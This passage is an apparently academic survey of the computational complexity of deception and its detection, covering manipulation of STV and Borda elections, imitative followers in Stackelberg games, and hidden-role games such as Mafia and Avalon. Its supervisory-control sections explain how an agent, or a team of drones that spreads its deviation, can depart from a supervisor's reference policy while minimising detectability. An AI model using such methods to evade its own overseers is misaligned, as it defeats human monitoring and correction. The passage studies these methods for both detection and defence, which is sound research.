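Dey and colleagues turn such a list into an election with one suspect, who voted for x. They adapt a construction from Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 proof that manipulating STV is hard. For the list above, not counting the suspect's ballot, x has 35 first places and y has 36. The election also has one candidate for each item and one spare candidate, and each of these has 34 first places.

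The election begins with a series of close contests between minor candidates, one for each group of items. The suspect's ballot can decide all of them. It breaks the tie in the first contest, and when STV eliminates the candidate it supports, the ballot transfers to another candidate and breaks the next tie. A single ranking therefore selects some groups and rejects the others. Selecting a group passes two extra votes to each of its item candidates, while rejecting it passes two extra votes to the spare candidate.

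What happens next depends on the selection:

- If the ballot selects {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, all the item candidates and the spare candidate reach 36. This leaves x last with 35, so STV eliminates x, and y goes on to win.
- If it selects {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, the candidates for items 5 and 6 still have 34. STV eliminates them before x, and their votes pass to x, who wins.
- If it selects all three groups, the spare candidate still has 34, and those votes also save x.

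Therefore, y can win only if the selected groups form an exact cover. The suspect is a possible manipulator exactly when an exact cover exists, so a fast test for possible manipulators would also solve exact cover quickly.

The construction requires many candidates, and even this small example has 24. With eight candidates, only 20,160 rankings put x above y, so an observer can try all of them for a single suspect. With three candidates, only three rankings put x above y, so an observer with ten suspects has 66 combinations to check. The hardness result therefore has little relevance to an ordinary STV election for one post with a handful of candidates. It could matter more when software agents vote on a long list of options.

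### Detection can be easier than manipulation

Under the Borda rule, an observer's problem can be easy when the deceivers' problem is hard. A single voter can quickly compute an insincere ballot that elects a chosen candidate, if one exists, using a method described in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021). For two or more voters working together, the problem is NP-complete. Testing voters for insincerity after the election takes polynomial time, however many there are.

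The manipulators' problem is hard because their ballots must also give points to candidates they don't want, without letting any of those candidates overtake their favourite. The observer doesn't have to solve this problem because the suspects' ballots already contain a solution. Because x won the election as cast, every other candidate's total is low enough, so the observer only needs to compare x with y.

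Detection isn't always easier than manipulation. Under STV, both problems are NP-complete even for a single voter. Dey and colleagues doubt that either problem can generally be translated into the other, since the manipulation problem doesn't depend on the manipulators' true preferences.

### What the answers prove

A "yes" answer shows only that the suspects could have manipulated the election. Any voter can claim to have voted sincerely, and the ballots can't disprove it. More computation wouldn't help, because the evidence is insufficient, as it was with the five mutual accusers.

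A "no" is more informative. If everyone else voted sincerely, it proves that the suspects didn't replace the sincere winner with a candidate they all preferred. But they may still have voted insincerely, either in a plan that failed or because somebody paid some of them to vote against their own preferences. The assumption about the other voters matters because the answer may also be "no" for a group that includes only some of the manipulators.

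A "yes" is also easier to prove than a "no", since an accuser only has to present one suitable ranking for each suspect. Under STV, some "no" answers have no short proof unless NP = coNP.

Dey and colleagues suggest that a record of many elections could provide better evidence, because a voter who is a possible manipulator unusually often might really be manipulating. The record would help only if the test flags manipulators more often than honest voters, and the difference could be small. In the plurality example, the test flags everyone who voted for the winner, so an honest voter who often backs narrow winners would be flagged often. Dey and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how many honest voters their test flags.

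Another approach uses evidence from outside the ballots. Russell and van Beek, in *Detecting Manipulation in Cup and Round Robin Sports Competitions*, look for teams that lose matches on purpose so that a chosen team wins the competition. They assume that an observer knows who should have won each match, for example from experts' judgements, and can therefore identify upsets. They also assume that conspirators will throw as few matches as possible, because each one increases the risk of being caught.

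In one example, a cup has 16 teams, and team 9 should beat team 1 in the final. Teams 13 and 16 want team 1 to win. Only team 14 can beat team 9, so teams 13 and 16 both lose to team 14 on purpose. Team 14 then knocks out team 9 and loses the final to team 1, as expected. Two upsets change the winner, and both losing teams belong to the conspiracy. Random upsets are much less likely to change the winner this efficiently.

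Russell and van Beek tested their method on real and randomly generated competitions. It could almost always identify a planted conspiracy quickly, and in competitions without one it often produced no false accusations, or only a few that were easy to dismiss. These results depend on the conspirators behaving as the method assumes, and a group willing to throw a few unnecessary matches would be harder to recognise. Russell and van Beek offer the method as a starting point for an investigation and say that it doesn't prove dishonesty.

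## Choosing a policy when the other agent may imitate another type

A patrol or an employer has to act on what it learns about another agent, whereas an observer after an election only has to interpret the ballots. An agent who knows this may behave misleadingly. The observer then has to choose a policy in advance under which the agent either gains nothing from deception or is soon detected.

### Committing first

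In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the *leader*, commits to a strategy, and the other, the *follower*, sees it and then responds. The leader may commit to a *mixed* strategy, which means choosing actions at random with fixed probabilities. The follower knows the probabilities but not which action will be drawn.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agency that defends two conservation areas from a poacher. The agency can patrol only one area at a time, and the poacher attacks one. The prices of wildlife products determine whether the poacher is type A or type B. The two types are equally likely, and only the poacher knows which he is.

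| Patrol | Attack | Defender's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the defender patrols area 1 with probability p, a type A poacher expects 3 − 4p from attacking area 1 and 4p/3 − 1 from attacking area 2. He prefers area 1 when p is below 3/4 and is indifferent at 3/4. The defender's best commitment against him is p = 3/4, which earns it 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 if he attacks area 1. The usual assumption is that an indifferent follower makes the choice that suits the leader, since a tiny change in p would make him prefer it. Against type B, the best commitment is p = 1/2, which earns the defender 0.

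### A poacher who never breaks character

If poachers always followed their true interests, the defender could learn their type by patrolling area 1 with probability 3/5, because type A would then attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. The defender could then switch to the best commitment against that type and would earn 0.25 on average.

But a type A poacher can do better by behaving as type B throughout. During the test he attacks area 2, which costs him 0.2 a time when he could have gained 0.6. The defender concludes that he is type B and divides its patrols equally. He then attacks area 1, as type B would, and earns

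½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1

instead of the 0 he would get by being truthful. The defender now earns 0 from both types.

This poacher does only what a real type B would do, so the defender can't identify him however long it watches or computes. But the defender can change its policy to make the imitation unattractive. Gan and colleagues propose keeping p = 3/4 for type A and setting p very slightly above 1/2 for type B. A real type B then prefers to attack area 2, so an imitator has to attack area 2 as well. That would give a type A poacher about −1/3, which is less than he gets by being truthful.

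| Defender's average payoff from | Type A | Type B | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful poachers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Type A imitating type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The adjusted policy | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

Removing the incentive to lie lowers the defender's utility by only 1/400. Using a single patrol strategy for both types would also make imitation pointless, but the best such strategy gives the defender a utility of 0.

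The remedy works only if an imitator has to keep acting like the type it imitates. Suppose the poacher can act as type B until the defender settles on its patrols, then attack wherever he likes. He would attack area 1 and again earn about 1, and the defender would learn that he wasn't type B only after the attack. Gan and colleagues leave this kind of imitator to future work.

### Which policies are hard to compute

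In the general model, the leader knows the possible types and how likely each one is. It commits to a menu with one entry per type. Each entry specifies a mixed strategy for the leader and an optimal response for a follower of that type. The follower sees the menu, chooses the entry that is best under its true payoffs, and behaves as that entry's type would.

When followers are truthful, the leader can find the best menu in polynomial time by solving a separate game for each type. If followers may be deceptive, the leader must choose the entries jointly, because changing the entry for one type can lead followers of any other type to imitate that type.

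Gan and colleagues studied four versions of the leader's problem. The leader may or may not require *incentive compatibility*, meaning that every type does at least as well by being truthful as by imitating another. Each entry may be a single outcome or a lottery over several.

| | One outcome per entry | Lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness not required | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Truthfulness required | NP-hard | Polynomial time |

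In all four versions, the problem takes polynomial time if the number of types is fixed.

The hardness proofs use *independent sets*, which are groups of nodes in a network with no links between them. For example, if each link joins two agents who accuse each other, the honest agents form an independent set. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard.

For single outcomes with truthfulness required, the proof turns each node of a graph into a follower type, with all types equally likely. The leader can earn 1 from type v only by playing a special action, a(v), against it. Type v then gets 0, but any type linked to v would get more than 0 by imitating v. If the leader earned 1 from two linked types, each would prefer to imitate the other. The types the leader earns 1 from must therefore form an independent set, so finding the best menu also finds the largest independent set.

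Even a rough approximation is hard. The leader can compute the menu that earns the most from each type separately, then use the best of these menus. With T types and payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, this earns at least 1/T of the best possible payoff, or 1% with 100 types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially larger share, such as 1/√T, even when the follower has only three actions.

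#### Why lotteries help

In another of Gan and colleagues' patrol games, the poacher has three equally likely types. One values both areas equally, one profits only from area 1, and one profits only from area 2. Without lotteries, the menu entry for the type that values both areas must specify one area for him to attack. The type that profits only from that area then gains by imitating him. The defender can earn a positive payoff from at most one type, so its average payoff is at most 1/3.

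With a lottery, the defender can toss a coin to decide which area this entry assigns to the poacher. A specialist who chose it would have to attack the wrong area half the time and lose 1/2 on average. Both specialists therefore tell the truth, and the defender's average payoff rises to 2/3.

Lotteries also make the calculation easier. Each lottery needs at most one outcome for each action the follower can take. If truthfulness is required, every condition on the menu is then a linear inequality in the probabilities, so the leader can find the best menu by linear programming in polynomial time.

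#### When the leader benefits from a lie

The problem stays hard without the truthfulness requirement because some lies help the leader. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A leader who knows these payoffs commits to defecting, and both players get −2. If the follower behaves throughout like someone who enjoys mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1.

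In Gan and colleagues' hardness proof for this version, one type on the menu has probability zero, and the leader earns something only when a follower pretends to be that type. The leader therefore tries to tempt as many types as possible into this lie. The types it can tempt at the same time again form an independent set.

#### How much ignoring deception costs

A leader that ignores deception can lose almost all of its payoff. In one of Gan and colleagues' games, it gets 0.5 by planning for deception and an arbitrarily small amount by trusting the follower. In randomly generated games, however, a trusting leader usually got nearly as much as it would have from truthful followers, partly because harmless and helpful lies offset the harmful ones. The loss grew with the number of follower types and was clearer when some types' interests conflicted with the leader's much more than others' did.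 We can infer little from these averages about a leader defending against a poacher or a hacker, whose interests oppose its own.

### Inventing a type

A follower who can imitate only types on a known list can easily find the best one by trying each. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that even if he can invent any payoffs, which gives him infinitely many options, he can still compute the best pretence in polynomial time.

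One example is equivalent to splitting a pound. The leader proposes to keep a share x, leaving 1 − x for the follower. If the follower refuses, the leader gets nothing and the follower takes an alternative worth α. When α is 0.1, the leader keeps 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1. But if the follower always acts as though his alternative were worth 0.99, the leader learns to keep only 0.01, and the follower gets 0.99.

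The leader's *maximin* payoff M, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does, limits such pretences. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can make an outcome look like the leader's best choice exactly when that outcome gives the leader at least M. To find its best pretence, the follower solves a linear program for each of its possible responses, finding the leader's strategy that maximises the follower's true payoff while giving the leader at least M.

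In the patrol game, M is about −0.0025. A type A poacher who could invent any payoffs would earn about 1.005, hardly more than the 1 he gets by imitating type B.

A follower can steer the leader with a simple strategy of threatening to respond as harmfully as possible to every commitment except the one he wants. These threats might reveal the deception, because fixed payoffs can't produce every pattern of responses. For instance, an action that is best for him against two mixed strategies must also be best against any blend of the two. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can bring about any outcome achievable with arbitrary threats by responding according to a single table of payoffs, which he can compute in polynomial time. A leader who checks only whether the responses fit some set of payoffs will therefore not detect the deception.

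The follower also has to keep the leader from choosing another commitment that looks equally good. In the pound game, if he acted as though his alternative were worth the full pound, the leader would expect nothing from any proposal and might choose any of them. If he instead acts as though it is worth £0.99, he gives up a penny but leaves the leader with only one best choice. He can usually remove such ties by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his payoff.

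Birmpas and colleagues call finding the leader's best policy against unlimited pretences "a very challenging problem", but they don't prove that it is hard. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that, in one class of games, leaders can also deceive followers who learn from past rewards.

### Disobeying without standing out

In a Stackelberg game, an imitator has to behave exactly like the type he imitates. An agent in a partly random environment has more freedom, because small departures from its instructions can look like chance.

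In *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) study a supervisor who gives an agent a *reference policy*, which specifies the probability of each action in each state. The supervisor sees the agent's states but not its actions. The agent has a different goal, such as reaching a forbidden state with at least a certain probability. A deceptive policy achieves that goal while keeping the agent's path as plausible as possible under the reference policy.

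Their measure of plausibility is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If Q(x) is the probability of path x under the agent's actual policy and R(x) is its probability under the reference policy, then

KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/R(x)),

where the sum is over all paths. The divergence is zero if the two policies produce the same paths equally often. It is infinite if the agent might follow a path that is impossible under the reference policy.

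In one example, the reference action leads to the forbidden state with probability 0.1, and another action always leads there. The agent wants to reach that state with probability at least 0.2. If it always takes the forbidden action, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. But it only needs to take that action one time in nine, which raises the probability to exactly 0.2. The divergence is then

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.04.

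The divergence measures how quickly evidence builds up. It is the average amount each run adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under the deceptive policy divided by their probability under the reference policy. For the observations to be 100 times more probable under the deceptive policy, the logarithm has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6. This takes two runs if the agent always deviates but about 104 if it deviates one time in nine. The supervisor will eventually detect either agent if it keeps watching, but the agent that deviates less often may need only a few runs to do its damage.

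### Why hiding is easier to compute than exposing

Once the supervisor has fixed the reference policy, the agent's problem is *convex*. Roughly, the function it minimises is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. In the example, the divergence is zero when the agent reaches the forbidden state with probability 0.1, and it rises steadily as that probability increases. The best choice is therefore the smallest probability that meets the agent's goal.

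When there are many states, Karabag and colleagues describe a policy by the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The rules of the environment and the agent's goal are then linear conditions on these numbers, and the divergence is a convex function of them, so standard methods can solve the problem efficiently.

The supervisor wants a reference policy that achieves the supervisor's goal and makes even the best deceptive policy as easy to detect as possible. In the example, suppose the supervisor wants the agent to reach one of two permitted states with probability at least 0.9. The original reference action achieves this, but it also leads to the forbidden state 10% of the time, so the agent can go there that often without appearing to disobey. Another action never leads to the forbidden state, so if the supervisor prescribes that one, a single visit there proves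 that the agent has disobeyed.

In general, the supervisor is maximizing a function that may have several local maxima. Suppose a deceptive policy goes left or right with equal probability, and the supervisor can set the reference probability of going left from 0.1 to 0.8. The divergence is zero at 0.5 and rises to 0.51 at 0.1 and 0.22 at 0.8. A supervisor that starts at 0.6 and makes small improvements will end at 0.8, the lower maximum. Comparing two maxima is easy, but 30 such choices have about a billion combinations of extremes, and the supervisor's own goal may prevent it from making each choice separately.

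*Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019), a revised version of the paper, proves that finding the best reference policy is NP-hard. A problem can have several peaks without being NP-hard.

The agent's advantage depends on what the supervisor can see. *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* shows that when the supervisor observes only part of the agent's behaviour, computing the best deceptive policy is also NP-hard. However, hiding part of a path from the supervisor can never increase the divergence, so the agent can use the policy it would have computed for a supervisor who sees everything and be no easier to detect. The hardness result is therefore not a reason for the supervisor to observe less. It is hard for the agent to take full advantage of what the supervisor can't see, but it can efficiently find the best policy within a restricted class, the mixtures of several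 policies.

Later work extends the model to other kinds of systems. For example, *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) covers continuous states, and *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) lets the agent vary how much of its main task it sacrifices for deception.

### Teams that share the risk

Agents working as a team can each deviate less than an agent acting alone. *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) considers a team that succeeds if at least one member reaches a target. In its example, the agents are delivery drones, and bad weather sometimes forces a drone to land at the target, so a drone that lands there on purpose can appear to have been forced down by the weather.

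Suppose there are ten drones, each of which has a 1% chance of landing at the target under its reference policy. The team wants at least one drone to land there with probability 0.5. If only one drone deviates, it needs a 45% chance of landing at the target, and its divergence is about 1.40. If all ten deviate equally, each needs a chance of only 6.7%, because

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

Each drone's divergence is then about 0.07, a twentieth of the lone deviator's. A supervisor judging the drones one at a time would need about 64 runs to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 for any one of them, compared with three or four for the lone deviator.

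The supervisor can recover much of this loss by testing whether the whole team is deceptive. The drones act independently, so their divergences add up to about 0.72, and six or seven runs are enough. The test helps only if the supervisor suspects the right group.

Probine and colleagues' algorithm minimises the largest divergence of any team member by solving a sequence of convex problems. Its running time grows linearly with the number of agents. Planning the team's behaviour jointly could make it even harder to detect, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with team size, and the agents would have to communicate while they act.

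Their paper also considers a supervisor that can remove only some of the agents. The team can then use decoys, which behave suspiciously enough to attract the supervisor's attention while the others complete the task.

### Settling for a good enough policy

In most of these models, the deceiver has the easier problem because it moves second. It has to find the best response to one known policy, while the observer has to choose among all policies, anticipating the deceiver's response to each. The observer's problem can still be tractable, as it is for the menus with lotteries.

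A leader who can use lotteries may therefore do well to require truthfulness, even though some lies would help the leader. With the best truthful menu, the leader always earns at least as much as with the best single strategy used for all types. In Gan and colleagues' simulations, leaders using truthful menus with lotteries earned nearly as much as they would have from honest followers, and their payoffs fell less as the number of types grew than if they had trusted the follower. The leader also learns the follower's type from these menus, which may not happen with a menu that rewards lying.

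The supervisor has no equally good substitute. Karabag and colleagues offer a method that improves the reference policy one state at a time, but it may stop at a local optimum, and they can't guarantee that it will converge. They also simplify the problem into a linear program, which can be solved quickly but is a different problem from the original.

However, the supervisor can measure exactly how well any proposed reference policy would work. The agent's problem is convex, so the supervisor can solve it too and find the smallest divergence a deceiver could achieve. It could score many candidate policies and use the best one. Similarly, a leader can test a menu by working out which entry each type would choose. Both tests assume that the observer knows what the deceiver wants. If the supervisor guards the wrong state, it may choose a policy that the agent can follow exactly while still reaching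 its real goal.

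## Bluffs and secret roles in games

Card players, like poachers who imitate another type, know that somebody will try to read them. In *Playing the bluffing game*, Parsons, Sierra and Kraus describe several algorithms for detecting bluffs, examine their complexity and apply one to a simple model of poker.

### How much a bet reveals

A *bluff* is a bet on a weak hand, meant to make the opponent give up. Suppose a bettor and a caller each put £1 into a pot. The bettor draws a strong card or a weak one with equal probability, and only she sees it. The caller's card beats the weak card and loses to the strong one. She may then bet another £1. If she does, he can either fold and give her the pot or add £1 to see her card.

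Her best strategy is to bet on every strong card and on one weak card in three. A quarter of her bets are then bluffs. Calling costs the caller £1 and wins him £3 if she is bluffing, so on average he gains

¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0,

the same as by folding. If she bluffed more often, he could profit by calling every time. If she never bluffed, he could safely fold to every bet. Bluffing can look like a purely psychological habit, but Kuhn observed in a simple poker game that it is part of optimal play, according to *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009).

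An algorithm that knows the player's strategy can calculate with one division that her bet is a bluff with probability ¼. It can't do better on a single hand, because she makes the same bet with either card.

A record of many hands can reveal a player who bluffs too much. Someone who bets on every card will always bet ten times in a row, while the optimal player does so with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Ten straight bets are thus 58 times as likely from the habitual bluffer. Calling against this bluffer gains £1 a hand on average compared with folding. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) applies this kind of reasoning to a broad class of poker games. It starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use, updates these probabilities as the opponent plays, and looks for a good response.

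The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of hands. A player who decides separately whether to bet on each of 50 hands has 2⁵⁰ strategies, or about 10¹⁵. If the observer saw every hand and treated the 50 decisions as independent, 50 tallies would be enough. But a bettor doesn't have to show her hand when her opponent folds, so the observer doesn't learn which of those bets were bluffs.

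### A town that can't find its mafia

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know each other's roles. The other players, the citizens, know only their own roles. Each day everyone votes to eliminate one player, who then reveals their side. Each night the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia first.

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) proves that the citizens' best strategy is to vote out a random player. To choose one fairly, all players announce random numbers simultaneously and use the sum to pick the player. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because the mafiosi could follow it too, behaving exactly like citizens until they became the majority.

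Random votes can defeat only a small mafia. If M of the R remaining players are mafiosi, M(M − 1)/R stays the same on average from one day to the next. In a town of 10,000 with 100 mafiosi, it starts at about 1. When 100 players remain, M(M − 1) therefore averages about 100, which corresponds to roughly ten mafiosi. Their share has risen from 1% to about 10%, because a citizen dies every night but a mafioso dies only when the random vote selects one.

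In a town of R players, the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia has around √R members. In Braverman and colleagues' simulations, the mafia won half the time with about 0.64√R members, or 64 in a town of 10,000. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves their conjecture that if the citizens act in a fraction α of the rounds, the balance point is around R^α. Ignoring constant factors, the balance point in a town of a million is 1,000 mafiosi in the ordinary game and 100 if the mafia kills twice for every vote.

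### What one detective changes

A *detective* is a citizen who can secretly learn one player's allegiance each night. Braverman and colleagues show that a single detective raises the balance point from around √R to a fixed fraction of R. In a large town, the citizens have a real chance against any mafia smaller than 1/49 of the population, and they become almost certain to win as the mafia's share shrinks.

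Surprisingly, the detective helps most by finding innocent people. He can expect to investigate only about half of the mafiosi before he dies, and if the mafia is a fixed fraction of a large town, the other half is still far larger than √R. Braverman and colleagues' strategy therefore uses him to build a group of citizens who can trust one another. In a town of 10,000 with 100 mafiosi, it works like this:

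1. The detective investigates random players for 1,000 nights. He has about an 80% chance of surviving this long.
2. By then he has cleared about 800 citizens who are still alive. He sends each of them an encrypted list of the group.
3. He asks the town to eliminate him. This reveals that he really was the detective, so the group knows the list is genuine.
4. Each day the group secretly agrees on a random player outside it. Its members all name that player in an anonymous ballot, in which other citizens abstain, and the town votes the player out.

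The group still doesn't know who the mafiosi are, but it outnumbers them eight to one and never votes to eliminate its own members. From this point, its probability of losing is at most 25%.

Without encryption, a detective can also wait until he has cleared more than half of the living players and then publish the list. The cleared majority then votes out everyone else, including any innocent players he hasn't cleared. This is riskier, since a mafia of around √R members has a fair chance of killing him first. With enough detectives, the citizens can almost certainly defeat any mafia that makes up a fixed share of the town below one half.

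*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategy for a game of Mafia with a detective. It covers the case of one mafioso. The detective anonymously submits a shuffled list of all the other players, encrypted in pieces so that the town can uncover only the next name when it needs one. The town votes out players from the top of the list while the detective investigates from the bottom. The town therefore never votes out the detective or anyone he has cleared, and the mafioso doesn't learn who the detective is.

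The mafioso could submit a rival list, but everyone else would then know that one of the two list-makers was guilty. With five or more players, they would have time to vote out both. His best option is to act like a citizen during the day and kill at random at night.

With five players and no detective, the mafioso wins if he survives votes among five and then three players, which has probability 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or 53%. With a detective, he has to survive a vote among the four players on the list, kill the detective that night, and then survive a vote among three. The probability is

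3/4 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/6.

If the trend in Brand's calculations holds, the mafioso's chance of winning with 101 players falls from about 12% to about 1%. Computational hardness protects the honest players here, because a mafioso who could break the encryption would know whom to kill. The optimal strategy against two or more mafiosi is still unknown. One of them could pose as the detective and another as a citizen, so a rival list would no longer prove everyone else innocent.

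### What it means to play well against traitors

In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study the general class of games like Mafia. A team of loyal players faces traitors who know everyone's allegiance, and one team's gain is the other's loss. The researchers had to define optimal play before they could ask how hard it is to compute.

Nash equilibrium is too weak because it only rules out improvements that one player can make alone. Suppose two loyal players earn 10 points if both go left, 1 if both go right, and nothing if they split up. Both going right is an equilibrium, even though a sensible team would go left.

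Another standard approach lets teammates make secret plans before the game, but in these games nobody knows at that point who their teammates will be. The order in which the teams choose their strategies also matters. If the traitors had to fix their strategy first, the loyal players could choose a strategy in which each of them announces the same long password. The traitors wouldn't know the password, so the loyal players could identify them and win.

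Carminati and colleagues therefore make the loyal team commit first. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is the loyal players' best joint strategy against traitors who know that strategy and respond as well as they can. The game's *value* is what the loyal team earns on average.

### Why private conversations help

Suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, and one of them is secretly a traitor. The loyal team wins only if all five choices match, including the traitor's. If the players can only talk in public, the traitor joins in as though loyal and hears everything the others agree on. The loyal players can then do no better than each toss a separate coin, and they win with probability 1/16.

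Private conversations raise this to 1/6. An imagined trustworthy mediator picks one of 12 patterns of five digits at random. In two of them all five digits match, and in the other ten exactly one player's digit differs. The mediator privately tells each player his own digit, and the loyal players follow this advice.

If the traitor's digit is 0, six patterns are equally likely. In four of them, one loyal player's digit differs from everyone else's, so the team has already lost. In the other two, the loyal players all have 0 or all have 1. The traitor can spoil only one of these, so the team wins in one case out of six. The mediator doesn't know who the traitor is and doesn't try to find out.

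A similar mediator works in any hidden-role game. Loyal players truthfully report what they have seen, and the mediator recommends an action to everybody. The traitors can lie, but only by sending reports that a loyal player might have sent, since anything else would expose them. This turns the problem into a two-player game between the mediator and an adversary who controls all the traitors. If the original game has H possible positions and at most k traitors, the new one has at most H^(k+1) positions. For 1,000 positions, that bound is a billion with two traitors but 10³³ with ten, so the method is efficient only for a fixed number of players.

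The loyal players don't need a real mediator if they are in the majority and can talk in private. They can use *secure multi-party computation*, protocols that let people compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

Carminati and colleagues show that the problem becomes hard without these conditions. The table gives the complexity of computing the value to a given accuracy for a fixed number of players.

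| Traitors | No communication | Public only | Private allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated minority | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Coordinated, any number | NP-complete | NP-hard | Open |
| Uncoordinated minority | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

Traitors are *coordinated* if one person in effect controls them all, for example when a hacker takes over several machines. The complexity class Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP. Solving one of its problems means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply.

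The distinction between public and private communication assumes that the traitors have unlimited computing power. If they don't, the loyal players can create private channels by encrypting their public messages, though people around a table can't easily do this. When players talk publicly, it isn't clear that any algorithm can compute the game's value in finite time, because there is no fixed limit on how much they might say.

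### Winning without identifying the traitor

The NP-hardness result for public communication holds even for three players, two loyal and one traitor, whose roles everybody knows. Nobody has to detect the traitor, so the difficulty comes from coordinating while the traitor can hear everything the loyal players say. A proof that optimal play is hard therefore doesn't show that detecting traitors is hard.

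A team can also play optimally without learning who the traitor is. In another example from Carminati and colleagues, two loyal players and one traitor elect a winner, whose team wins the game. If the loyal players' role cards are identical, the traitor can copy whatever they do, so the loyal team wins at most two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose one of the two loyal cards is marked, and each player announces whether his card is marked. The two loyal players give different answers, so the traitor has to repeat one of them. The player whose answer is unique must be loyal, so the loyal players elect him and always win, even though the announcements alone don't show which of the other two is the traitor. As with mutual accusations, finding one honest agent can be easier than finding the liars.

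Some games do require loyal players to identify the traitors. Suppose five players include two traitors, and each loyal player must name both for the team to win. There are ten possible pairs, and if all are equally likely, the loyal team can win only one time in ten, even with private communication. It would always win if the roles were public. Carminati and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, since the loyal team can win at least one time in ten with hidden roles in any game with five players and two traitors that it would be sure to win with public ones.

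### Solving Avalon

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a board game in which players vote on whom to send on a series of missions. Any traitor on a mission can make it fail, and the loyal team needs three successes in five rounds. There are two traitors when five or six people play. Some versions add special roles:

- *Merlin* is loyal and knows who the traitors are, but the traitors win if they can name him at the end.
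- *Mordred* is a traitor whom Merlin can't see.
- *Percival* is loyal and sees Merlin and the traitor *Morgana*, but can't tell which is which.

A five-player game has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that players can tell apart. The mediator makes it much smaller, because it can tell everyone which mission to propose and approve, and the traitors can't stop this. The largest version that Carminati and colleagues solved had 26 million possible endings. An approximate solution took less than ten minutes, and exact solutions took hours. These are the loyal team's chances of winning:

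| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.558 | Too large to solve |

With Merlin alone, the loyal team wins the five-player game with probability exactly 2/3 under optimal play. There are three loyal players, so the traitors can identify Merlin one time in three by guessing at random. To reach 2/3, the loyal team must complete its missions every time without giving the traitors any clue about who Merlin is. These figures assume the players can communicate privately, which the usual table game doesn't allow.

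A Merlin who faces two Mordreds knows nothing about the traitors. With five players, the loyal team still has a 0.278 chance of winning, compared with 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if Merlin were only a liability. Carminati and colleagues attribute the difference to the same effect as the marked card, since one loyal player now holds a card that the others don't.

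## How hard it is to compute a good deception

Deceivers can face hard computational problems too. If nobody can find the most profitable lie in a reasonable time, nobody may tell it, which would protect the observer without any effort on the observer's part. If an unproven hypothesis is true, this may apply to a corrupt party that wants to hide every honest agent in an audit network as cheaply as possible. But the protection is weak if the deceiver can easily find a lie that is nearly as good, or just good enough.

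### Hardness as a defence for elections

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed using computational hardness to protect elections. Since no reasonable voting rule prevents all insincere voting, they looked for a rule under which a useful insincere ballot is hard to find. Under the rule they presented, anyone can compute the winner efficiently, but working out how to exploit the other voters' preferences is NP-complete. They also found that many standard rules lack this protection.

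Their rule, a variant of the Copeland rule, is obscure. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved a similar result for STV, which Ireland uses to elect its president.

Both proofs need an unlimited number of candidates, because a voter can try every ranking when there are only a few. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that the problem is also easy for a group of conspirators if all votes count equally, because the result depends only on how many of them submit each ranking. With three candidates and 100 conspirators, there are about 97 million combinations, which a computer can check.

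The problem becomes harder when some votes count for more than others, as in a shareholders' meeting. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a coalition can elect a chosen candidate is then NP-complete. This holds with as few as three candidates under Borda and STV, and four under maximin and Copeland.

The proof for Borda uses the *partition problem*, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For the list 3, 2, 2, 1, the proof constructs an election with four conspirators who want to elect p. Their votes have weights 18, 12, 12 and 6, which are six times the numbers in the list. Of the other voters, 23 rank the candidates a, b, p and 23 rank them b, a, p, so a and b get 69 points each from them and p gets none.

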